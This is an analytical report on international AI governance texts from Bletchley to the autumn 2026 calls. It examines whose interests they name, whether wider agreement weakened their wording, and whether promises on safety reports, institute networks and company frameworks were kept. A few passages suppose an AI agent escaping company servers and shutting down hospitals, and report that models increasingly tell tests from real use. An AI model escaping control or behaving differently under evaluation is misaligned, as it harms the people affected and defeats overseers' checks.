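| Seoul government texts | "All states"; "vulnerable groups" | Fairly shared benefits; severe risks | Governments, developers, safety institutes | People affected by models in internal use |
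| Paris Statement | People and the planet | Access, good work, sustainability | Governments; founders of its platform | People at risk from loss of control |
| New Delhi Declaration | "Humanity"; "future generations" | AI's benefits | Governments and industry, voluntarily | People harmed by AI |
| Call for Control | "Society"; countries in "all regions" | Human control; fair access | Companies, governments, UN members | Workers |
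| Paris Call | "Our nations"; "citizens, businesses and institutions" | Progress; misuse, loss of control | Governments and developers | Most workers |
| Global Digital Compact | "Humanity" | Benefits; representation | UN members | People affected by military AI |
| US–China text, September 2026 | Two countries | Unspecified risks and benefits | Two governments | Everyone else |
| San Francisco Declaration | Supply-chain partners | Supplies and secrets | Ten governments | Countries outside the group |

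The last column is partly a matter of judgement. It lists people whose stake in a text's subject the drafters did not mention.

### "The good of all" and "our nations"

The Bletchley Declaration, in the version published by the UK government, uses "the good of all" twice and "for good and for all" twice, and does not limit who "all" covers. Three years later, the Paris signatories began with "our shared interest and common responsibility" and described AI as a driver of progress "for our nations". This limits the group to the signatories' nations, which is odd because half of the signatories on the Dutch government's list are companies. They include OpenAI and Microsoft, which are American, although the United States did not sign.

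The Bletchley governments and the Paris signatories largely agreed about the dangers of frontier AI, but they described the stakes differently. The Bletchley governments also listed bias, privacy and other everyday concerns. The Paris signatories wanted to protect businesses as well as citizens, and to give AI companies legal certainty "for their economic development". The Paris Call therefore treats companies both as a source of risk and as having interests that governments promise to look after.

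People can share an interest in clean air without having to do anything about it. By adding a common responsibility, the Paris signatories accepted that they each had work to do, and the developers signed commitments to do some of it. At Bletchley, governments had assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" in a text that no developer signed.

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a French company's servers and shut down hospitals across Peru, a country that joined neither text. Bletchley's "all" includes a Peruvian patient, but nobody at Bletchley agreed to compensate her. The Paris signatories' "our nations" excludes her, but their governments recognised a need for laws that protect "those affected" by large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". That promise is weak, but her lawyer could make slightly more use of it than of Bletchley's reference to the good of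 all.

The signatories who used the phrase "our nations" also called the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global", and they wanted test methods and results to be more accessible to countries in different regions. It would therefore be unfair to treat the phrase as proof of selfishness.

### Three meanings of a shared interest

The drafters of these texts use "shared" and "common" for at least three different things, and each would ask something different of a signatory.

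Some shared interests are national interests that happen to overlap, where two governments want the same thing for separate reasons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Listing AI with traded goods suggests that cooperation on it is being treated like trade. A country can buy another's soybeans while the price is good and later buy them elsewhere without wronging anyone. Likewise, a signatory whose interests merely overlap with another's only has to cooperate for as long as it benefits, and to be honest about when it stops benefiting.

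**A good that no state can secure alone.** Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes a gap in AI governance that "no single state or industry consortium can bridge" and argues for a dedicated institution. The Paris signatories likewise start from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself.

This is more demanding than an overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network for testing dangerous models costs 20 and is worth 5 to each of ten countries. No country would pay 20 to gain 5. If all ten split the bill, each pays 2 and comes out 3 ahead. But a country that lets the other nine pay comes out 5 ahead, so each is tempted to drop out, and if they all do, there is no network. A signatory that takes this kind of interest seriously has to pay its share even when it could avoid paying, and let the others check that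 it has. None of the texts in the table sets any signatory's share.

GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* reports on researchers who wanted AI to help solve the world's biggest problems while respecting human rights and privacy. Economists usually reserve "public good" for something that nobody can be excluded from, such as a lighthouse. Safety from an escaped AI system fits that definition better than AI itself does, because everyone would share in that safety, while companies can easily exclude people from a model by charging for it.

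Shared interests can mean the rights or welfare of individual people, to whom a government has obligations whatever other governments do. Sancin (2024), in *Selected Aspects of Intersections Among Artificial Intelligence*, points out that human rights law treats the right to life as the supreme right, which states may not suspend even during a war or another emergency. A signatory could not excuse a violation by saying that a rival had done the same. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, argue for a comprehensive framework on AI and human rights under international law.

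Rights and welfare can also conflict. Software that decides which patients get a hospital bed might save more lives overall while wrongly turning away people with a rare disease. Someone who prioritizes total welfare may accept that, but someone who prioritizes rights will want those patients to be able to challenge the decision.

The differences affect how a government acts. Suppose a company finds that its AI agent has broken into a hospital network abroad. If countries' interests merely overlap, the company's government warns the hospital's government because it hopes for the same favour in return. If the countries are protecting a joint good, it also enters the incident in a register that every country can use to look for the same flaw. If individuals matter in their own right, someone has to tell the hospital's patients.

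The US–China incident channel fits the first of these responses. The Call for Control requests the second when it refers to "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". No text in the table promises the third, though the Paris text comes close in its passage on protecting people affected by large-scale damage.

### Common heritage and common concern

International lawyers have two established ideas for things that matter to everyone. Both carry more definite duties than "the good of all".

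In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction as the *common heritage of mankind*. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions, but did not say exactly what the phrase meant. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned it into specific rules. No state or company may claim the seabed itself, and states may use the area only for peaceful purposes. An international authority controls mining there and must share the proceeds fairly and pay particular attention to developing countries.

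Space law has a weaker and a stronger version of the common heritage idea. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims and calls exploration "the province of all mankind", but it creates no institution to share out the gains. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the full idea to the Moon's resources, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

Climate law uses the phrase *common concern of humankind*, which appears in the preamble to the 1992 UN climate convention. It doesn't change who owns a coal-fired power station or whose territory it stands on, but it means that other countries have a legitimate interest in the station's emissions. The phrase creates few duties by itself. Under the convention's articles, states must report their emissions and cooperate, and richer countries are expected to act first and help pay.

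Neither phrase appears in the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi or in the two calls of autumn 2026. Bletchley's "risks of shared concern" sounds similar but has no such legal meaning. The closest diplomatic statement to common heritage is probably the remark by China's spokeswoman that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, but China has not offered to put its own companies' models under an international authority.

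Wye and Su (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind*, apply the heritage idea to AI by proposing to treat its basic components as an intellectual commons. They would free certain technologies from intellectual property protection so that more people could experiment and build new applications, and they discuss open-access and open-data licences as tools for doing this.

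The first difficulty is that companies already own the leading models and have spent fortunes on them, whereas nobody owned the deep seabed when Pardo spoke. Wye and Su avoid part of this problem by concentrating on basic components, but a free algorithm is of limited use to a university without the chips to run it. The second is that open access can work against control, because nobody can recall the copies if a component turns out to be dangerous.

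*Commons-governed* AI is a less sweeping idea. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies ways communities can jointly manage training data, model weights, tests and pooled computing power. It builds on a dispute about shared resources. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people will ruin a common pasture, because whoever adds a cow gets all the gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that lasted because a defined group used them and made its own rules.

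Ostrom's answer is encouraging for universities that want to share a computing cluster, but it is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, because the communities she studied had boundaries and could keep outsiders from taking whatever they liked. Ten governments that share model tests among themselves may be running a successful commons, but it belongs only to those ten governments.

Common concern looks like the better fit for frontier AI because a model trained in one country may cause damage in another, much as emissions do. A common concern limits how far any government can claim that its AI is a purely domestic matter. If governments accepted the comparison, each would have to report on the most dangerous models in its territory, answer other states' questions about them, and help poorer countries test models for themselves. The Call for Control asks for much of this without using the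 legal term. The United States would probably resist because it rejects global governance, and Russia probably would too because it wants each state to choose its own controls.

The climate convention also suggests a way to begin. It is a framework convention, a treaty in which states first agree on general principles and institutions and negotiate the harder obligations later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for one on AI. Governments would not need to agree on everything at once, but the process takes time. Five years passed between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission targets. AI can change a great deal in that time, as ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Paris Call.

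### People without a seat

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) compared seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the result as a paradox, in which there are many frameworks but few states take part continuously in the main ones. The count is now out of date because the New Delhi summit and the UN Dialogue have since brought in many more governments, but attending a meeting does not mean a government helped shape its text.

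Giving a government a seat may also do little for its citizens. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Myanmar, where the army had seized power five years earlier, among the New Delhi endorsers. Equality between states gives that government the same standing as any other without giving the people it rules a separate way to object.

People in non-signatory states may benefit from some commitments but not others. An American may well benefit from the shutdown mechanisms that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris, even though the US government did not sign. But governments, not companies, promised protected channels for whistleblowers. If an engineer in San Francisco saw her employer break its promise, the Paris Call would not give her the protected channel that a colleague in London should have.

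The Carnegie Endowment (2024) distinguishes bodies that only states can join from those that also include companies and civil society. Wider membership does not guarantee balanced representation. For example, none of the civil society groups named as Paris signatories in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) is a trade union.

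Workers appear in several texts, mostly as people who need training. The ministers at Seoul hoped that workers could become "confident users and developers of AI" and wanted to "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety", according to the text from the Australian government. The New Delhi participants noted principles for reskilling. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm might have other priorities, such as a right to see how the algorithm works.

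The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, gives workers a voice. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and the four can vote differently. An AI summit could do the same without inventing a new principle. The model works less well where a government controls the unions, and it would leave out people with informal jobs, including many who label data.

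Future generations are harder to represent because nobody can ask them what they want. The New Delhi participants wrote that today's choices "will shape the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit", but they did not say that this creates a duty to those generations. Neither the governments at Bletchley and Seoul nor the signatories in autumn 2026 mentioned future generations. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews whether they take long-term effects into account. An AI institution could have a similar official, with the right to see test results and publish objections.

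An official who weighs the interests of both present and future people would face a conflict. If slower development delays a cancer drug by two years, some people alive now will die who could have been treated, but if faster development ends in a permanent loss of control, everyone born afterwards will be harmed. The argument for giving the future some weight, like the argument for putting control first, is strongest where a mistake can't be undone.

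### What people say they want

Some of these people have answered surveys, though often on a slightly different subject. The most direct evidence on international rules comes from Germany, where the polling institute Forsa questioned 1,000 people on 9 and 12 October 2026 for the magazine *Internationale Politik*. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Umfrage*, 70 per cent thought worldwide rules for the use of AI were "very important", 19 per cent thought they were "important", and 9 per cent did not think they were important.

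Support was broad even in the groups where it was weakest. Among people aged 18 to 29, only 47 per cent chose "very important", but another 38 per cent chose "important". Among voters for the far-right AfD, the most sceptical party group, 71 per cent chose one of those two answers. However, the reported question did not mention any trade-offs. Some of the 89 per cent might change their minds if worldwide rules meant slower growth or a large say for China.

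MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of US voters surveyed for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. This preference is hard to reconcile with the White House's dislike of anything that might stifle the industry. The poll does not show that Americans want global rules, because someone can support a strict American agency and also think that foreigners should have no say in it.

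Two larger surveys from September 2026, each of 37 countries, seem at first to contradict each other:

- Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of its countries, as Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported. Gallup's own account, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that people in Western countries were very worried and that trust varied widely.
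- Pew Research Center found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, and that many were also pessimistic about inequality, according to Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

The two headline results are compatible, since a nurse may like the software that writes up her notes and still expect the hospital's typists to lose their jobs to it. Neither result is about governance, but together they fit poorly with the texts of autumn 2026, whose signatories do not mention job losses. The omission is defensible, since a government can retrain people or tax companies without a summit. But it means the danger those governments present as shared by everyone is not the one that most clearly worries people across these surveys.

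People also disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to do so effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. People who want common rules may therefore still object to the governments best placed to enforce them.

### How to tell whether an interest is really common

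A signature is weak evidence that a government shares the declared interest, because it may sign to please the host. Better evidence would be how the government acts when serving that interest means giving something up, and especially how far its response depends on other countries.

Suppose several governments agreed to halt any model that failed a test of human control, and one of them then broke the agreement. A government that had joined only because its interests overlapped with the others' would reconsider whether halting its own models still served its interests. A government that saw safety as a joint good might keep to the rule while pressing the offender to return, but would probably abandon it if enough others left. A government that believed it owed safety to individuals would keep halting dangerous models on its own territory whatever the others did.

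Pollsters could look for the same differences among the public. They could ask half of respondents whether they would accept a six-month delay to new AI models if every major country did the same, and ask the other half whether they would accept it even if the other countries refused. A large gap between the answers would suggest that people see the delay as a joint good, while a small gap would suggest that they care about the rule for its own sake. Asking in Kenya, India and Peru as well as Germany and the United States would show whether the interest extends beyond the countries that usually draft the declarations.

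It also matters which countries would have to give something up. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, which is a good sign that the worry is not confined to rich countries, but neither has a leading developer that mandatory testing would slow down. Independent scientific agreement also helps show that a concern is shared. According to the United Nations, its scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The panel can establish that people in many countries are exposed to a danger, but not that their governments would give anything up to prevent it.

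Of the interests in the table, human control is perhaps the most clearly shared. The 22 leaders, Russia's representative at the Security Council and Xi have all supported it. So far, this agreement has required little of any of them. It would be far more convincing if the US or Chinese government ordered one of its own companies to stop a profitable model because it endangered people in other countries.

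## Does wider agreement mean weaker wording?

The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers when India released it and doesn't contain the word "risk". CEPA links the two facts, arguing that the breadth was "by design" because a declaration built on playbooks and guiding principles creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The simplest version of the claim is that a declaration loses some content with each added signatory.

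If an agreement needs everyone's consent, it can go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal described this in 1980, in work on fisheries negotiations, and called it the "law of the least ambitious program". Suppose five governments would accept rules on AI testing up to a strictness of 8, 7, 7, 5 and 2 out of ten. Rules that all five accept can't be stricter than 2. If the host lets the most reluctant government stay away, the limit rises to 5. Adding a sixth government with a limit of 6 changes neither result.

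So the theory doesn't really support the simple claim that wider agreement means weaker wording. It implies that the strength of the wording depends on how reluctant the most reluctant signatory is, and on whether the host insists on including that government. Group size matters only because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant government.

### Counting the words

The counts below cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, footnotes and lists of signatories. They use the versions from the UK government, the Australian government, the Council of the EU, the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the President of the Republic of Finland and the Dutch government. The count for "risk" includes the plural and compounds such as "risk-based", and the count for "safety" excludes "safe". A sentence counts as a promise if the signatories, or a named group of them, "commit",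 "are committed" or "resolve" to do something, but not if it only uses a noun such as "our commitment". Signatory numbers come from the first full lists, because a government that joined later can't have changed the wording.

| Text, from fewest signatories to most | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | Both, per 1,000 words | Promises | Which of the US, China, UK and India signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
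| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries, EU | 4 | 8 | 18 | 0 | US, UK |
| Paris Call | 9 governments, 9 companies | 13 | 4 | 19 | 9 | UK |
| Call for Control | 20 countries, European Commission | 5 | 3 | 34 | 0 | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, EU | 22 | 20 | 24 | 5 | US, UK, India |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, EU | 18 | 12 | 26 | 4 | All four |
| Paris Statement | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | China, India |
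| New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries, EU, IFAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | All four |

The two texts with the most signatories use the words least, as the claim predicts. Among the other five the pattern is reversed, and the Seoul Declaration, with the fewest signatories, has the lowest rate of the five. The rank correlation between the number of signatories and the rate per 1,000 words is about −0.4, on a scale from −1 (the two orderings are exactly opposite) to 1 (they are identical). With only seven texts, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about four times in ten.

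The number of promises doesn't rise or fall with the size of the group either. The Paris Call has the most, with nine, but the Seoul Declaration and the Call for Control came from similarly small groups and have none. Three of the Paris Call's promises bind only developers. Only one of the Ministerial Statement's five promises is about safety, and it is a resolution to work on future reports about AI risk.

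Word counts are a crude measure. The ministers' total for "safety" includes a reference to "social safety nets". The words chosen for counting also favour one kind of content. The New Delhi participants wrote a good deal about access and skills, and would rank near the top if those words were counted.

Published counts have the same weakness, and they also depend on which documents the analyst includes. Singh and colleagues, for example, found a steady decline in references to AI safety from one summit to the next. But the Seoul ministers' statement uses "safety" 20 times, more than the Bletchley declaration does. If that statement replaced the Seoul leaders' declaration in the analysis, the count would rise from Bletchley to Seoul before falling.

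*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on the website of the Indian technology-policy researcher Sunil Abraham, gives much higher figures for Bletchley, with 82 uses of "safety" or "safe" and 57 of "risk". The declaration itself has 15 and 18, so the totals must include other documents from the summit. The page also reports no use of "open" in the New Delhi text, although the phrase "open-source AI applications" appears there. In all these counts, the language of danger declines between Bletchley and New Delhi, but by different amounts.

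### Bletchley and the Seoul ministers

The Bletchley governments, including China's, agreed on the word "catastrophic" and went beyond what smaller groups had agreed before. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) compares the declaration with earlier texts and finds that almost all of the declaration's everyday concerns, such as transparency, bias and privacy, were already in agreements like the OECD's AI principles. The declaration stood out for its passage on frontier AI, so a more varied group of countries had added the most alarming content in the document.

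China may not have been the reluctant party. Fortune (2023) reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contained. They didn't speak for their government, but Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for the British prime minister, found officials and companies in Beijing more willing to talk than he had expected. It was like "pushing on an open door", he says in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave him a list of dangers very similar to the Western one, including systems that replicate themselves.

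Clifford's account also contains the best evidence for the theory. The British hosts assumed that a wide group would agree on less, and they planned for it. Clifford says they expected the global part of the summit to be "thin" and said so from the start, while building a second layer among Western countries that was "quite thick and getting thicker". Fortune quotes Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, as saying that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions with "like-minded countries".

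Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, suggested that Bletchley had been an easy case because governments only had to acknowledge that a new technology was important. He expected more trouble once they tried to set limits. The declaration supports his view, since all four of its resolutions are about cooperation, research or dialogue. A government loses little by admitting a danger but may lose a lot by accepting a limit on its companies. Wider agreement may therefore weaken what governments promise to do more than how they describe the risks.

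The Seoul texts fit this reading fairly well. The ministers of 27 countries and the EU described severe risks that the eleven leaders had left out of their declaration a day earlier, but the ministers promised very little about those risks.

The leaders' annex uses "safety" another 14 times, so the declaration and annex together use the word about as often per 1,000 words as the ministers' statement. But the leaders described no severe risk in either document. The most likely explanation is that leaders set priorities and ministers handle the details.

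At Seoul, any weakening seems to have come from added topics rather than added countries. The leaders gave innovation equal rank with safety in the text with the fewest signatories of all. In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, Lele and Pradhan (2026) think it fair to say that themes such as innovation, inclusion and industrial policy diluted the focus on safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their technology, treats the addition of innovation at Seoul as an early sign of the change that followed.

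### The same governments, different texts

The G7 offers a cleaner test because its membership stayed the same, so new signatories cannot explain a change in its wording. In 2023 its code of conduct for AI developers covered tests for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves. In June 2025 the G7 issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity in which the word "safety" appears "exactly zero times", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025).

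Kraus considers the change of government in Washington a major cause, alongside competition with China, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success. He adds that the change of government can't be the only cause, because France changed course before Donald Trump's election. In late 2023 the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although France had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. The French developer Mistral AI had been founded in the meantime, and one of its co-founders was a former French digital minister.

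The French government's aims also shaped the Paris Statement. Transformer's *Leaked* reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". RUSI, citing The Times, says American officials wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the UN. The signatories left out existential risk but kept the other two, and the United States didn't sign. The French probably left out existential risk because they didn't want it there themselves, since they would have cut all three if they had been cutting whatever the Americans disliked.

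The host's aims can also lead to both wider agreement and weaker wording, making it look as if one caused the other. RUSI notes that France presented its summit as AI's version of the UN climate conferences, after two summits with a tight focus and limited participation. A host that wants a large event on many subjects will invite more countries and devote less of the text to frontier safety. Wider agreement and less text on safety would then go together even if no signatory had asked for cuts. An interviewee who attended all four summits told the Carnegie Endowment that the turn to economic opportunity in Paris partly reflected Europe's wish not to be known only as a regulator.

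### What the drafts show

Drafts can show whether a declaration's wording weakened as more governments joined. EU governments discussed versions of the Paris Statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and according to the Council of the EU, the final version reflected their comments. Yet the 30 January draft obtained by Transformer is almost identical to the version the Council circulated on 7 February. Apart from a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses, the main difference is one sentence on governance. In the January draft, participants took note of discussions in other forums, while in the February version they had "worked towards a mapping" of the field. The published statement uses the January wording of that sentence.

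The New Delhi text changed even less. The revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 differs from the final declaration only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the blanks for the endorsers. On 13 February the Council circulated it again as the text the European Commission would endorse. India was still collecting signatories a week later, and the governments that joined in those last days removed nothing from it.

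Signatories that joined the Paris Statement late did not affect its wording either. HCAMag's longer list of signatories includes the Vatican, which seems unlikely to have wanted anything removed.

This evidence counts against the idea that every signature requires weaker wording, but the least ambitious parties may still have weakened the text. The February draft from New Delhi was already a revision, so a reluctant government could have had wording removed in December or January. India's officials could also have left out whatever they expected the United States or China to reject, which would leave no record of an objection.

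### Who signed what

The United States, China, Britain and India appear together on only two of the seven texts, Bletchley and New Delhi. Bletchley has the second-highest rate in the table and New Delhi has the lowest. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, and 27 of its 29 original signatories endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, which does not contain the word "risk". The two exceptions were Nigeria and Türkiye.

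The New Delhi endorsers also included 61 newcomers, but countries such as Fiji and Liechtenstein probably didn't insist on deleting "risk". Larger groups have also agreed on stronger wording. In 2024, the 193 members of the UN General Assembly asked one another to stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law, which is firmer than anything in the New Delhi text. A new American government and a host with different priorities are better explanations for the change.

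Of the texts in the table, the United States signed the Bletchley text and both Seoul texts under Joe Biden, but only the New Delhi Declaration under Donald Trump. The day before that declaration came out, the United States also signed one with India alone, which promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as the Oman Observer reported. It was much blunter than the New Delhi Declaration, which had 88 signatories. Small groups can write more definite texts, but these need not be more cautious about AI.

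China signed the three texts with the most signatories and none of the four with fewer. India signed only the four largest. Both governments say that AI rules should come from broad forums, which would explain the pattern, but it would also make sense if they were rarely invited to small ones. China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration but, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, did not rule out taking part in future. Britain signed every text except the Paris Statement and the Call for Control.

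The autumn 2026 texts best support the theory. Neither the United States nor China signed them, and their signatories asked for an international institution and promised shutdown mechanisms. Sixteen of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months earlier, so they were willing to go further once they no longer needed everyone's agreement. But by then AI systems had also broken into real-world systems, as the Call mentions, so the leaders may have gone further because they were more worried.

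The seven texts include several clear exceptions to the claim that each added signatory removes content, which is enough to reject it. But they can't show how much of the decline in Paris and New Delhi came from having more signatories. The host, the American government and the number of signatories all changed in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. The texts also aren't independent, since many of the same governments signed several of them and drafters built on earlier wording. To separate the causes, a researcher would need every draft and the name of whoever asked for each change. The EU papers give dates and versions but not names.

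The answer matters for the two-track summits that Velasco and colleagues propose. A small core track on the safety of advanced AI would help if large groups weaken the wording, but much less if the most reluctant government is one the track must include, as the United States was in 2026.

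## Have signatories done what they promised?

Most promises in the series are too vague or too recent to check, but several from Bletchley and Seoul specified an output or a deadline. Governments have mostly kept their promises to create something, such as a report or a network of institutes, but they missed the deadline for the one plan that might have led to limits on AI developers. Most of the companies published their own safety rules as promised, but several have since loosened them.

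### The scientific report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks, and the report that Yoshua Bengio chairs was meant to provide it. At Seoul, the ministers noted an interim version and, in the text published by the Australian government, looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". The final report came out in January 2025, a few weeks before that summit. The ministers had also resolved to work together on future reports, and the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

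This is the most clearly kept promise in the series, but it is harder to tell whether governments now share an understanding. According to the website of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The 29 include China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. The case for a joint report was that rivals would find its warnings hard to dismiss, and that case is weaker if one of the two largest AI powers stays out.

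The second edition also covers less than the first, which dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier. Bengio explains that uncertainty is greatest there and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, can cover the rest. This division of work is sensible, but the summits' own report no longer examines several of the everyday harms that the Bletchley governments called urgent.

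The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. In a foreword to the report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that risk management frameworks worldwide were "still immature" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The declaration from the summit India hosted that month mentions neither risk nor thresholds, which shows that a government can endorse a scientific warning and still leave it out of the text it negotiates.

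### The network of institutes

The leaders at Seoul set no deadline for the network they hoped to build "among key partners". Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) cites the Seoul Statement of Intent as its basis. The members planned to advance research on risks, develop common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results, and help other countries take part.

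In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the omission. The network's purpose had also shifted. Its founders had wanted to suggest solutions to AI's risks "in order to minimize harm". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the aim as measuring what advanced systems can do, and the benefit as public trust, which helps people adopt AI.

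The change may matter less than the new name suggests. Testing was already central to the network's plans, and its ten members stayed the same. The United States and Britain had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year, so the network may have needed a neutral name to keep the United States as a member. The change could still matter, because an institute that only measures a danger can leave others to decide how to respond.

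The network completed its first guidance document in 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for independent evaluators and covers four tasks: choosing tests that fit a stated objective, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping proper records. To compare two models, for example, evaluators need to know which settings produced the answers and how each tester scored them. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

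Good testing methods are increasingly needed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network, and this one only partly meets that description. Kenya is its only African member, and it has no members from Latin America. China is not a member either.

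### The missing thresholds

The Seoul ministers had hoped to propose risk thresholds before the French summit of February 2025, but the Paris Statement contains no proposals and no promise to continue the work. Twenty-one months later, the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to establish "a common framework" for managing the risks of frontier models, according to the text published by the Dutch government.

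The ministers' wording was cautious enough for them to say that they broke no promise. Setting a risk threshold is also difficult, because governments would have to agree on how much harm, and at what probability, is too much. If they agreed to reject any model that added more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack killing 10,000 people, they would still need a way to estimate that chance. One of them would then have to tell a company in its own country that its model had failed.

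Without shared thresholds, companies set their own, and some base them partly on other companies' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind judges dangerous capabilities against what is already "widely available". Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular threat. If one company releases a riskier model, the others can release riskier models too without crossing their own thresholds.

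### What the companies published

All 16 companies at Seoul said they would publish safety frameworks before the French summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the commitments would "ensure" that companies were transparent and accountable about their plans. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

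Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. xAI had a draft in February 2025 but released the final version only in August, six months after the deadline.

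Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a safety framework by early June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call, which builds on the Seoul commitments. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies with the most capable models give a framework to regulators. Regulators might therefore see a framework that Mistral promised to the public but has not published.

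Two groups have scored the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, from the French non-profit SaferAI, marked all 12 from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may".

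The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
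| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

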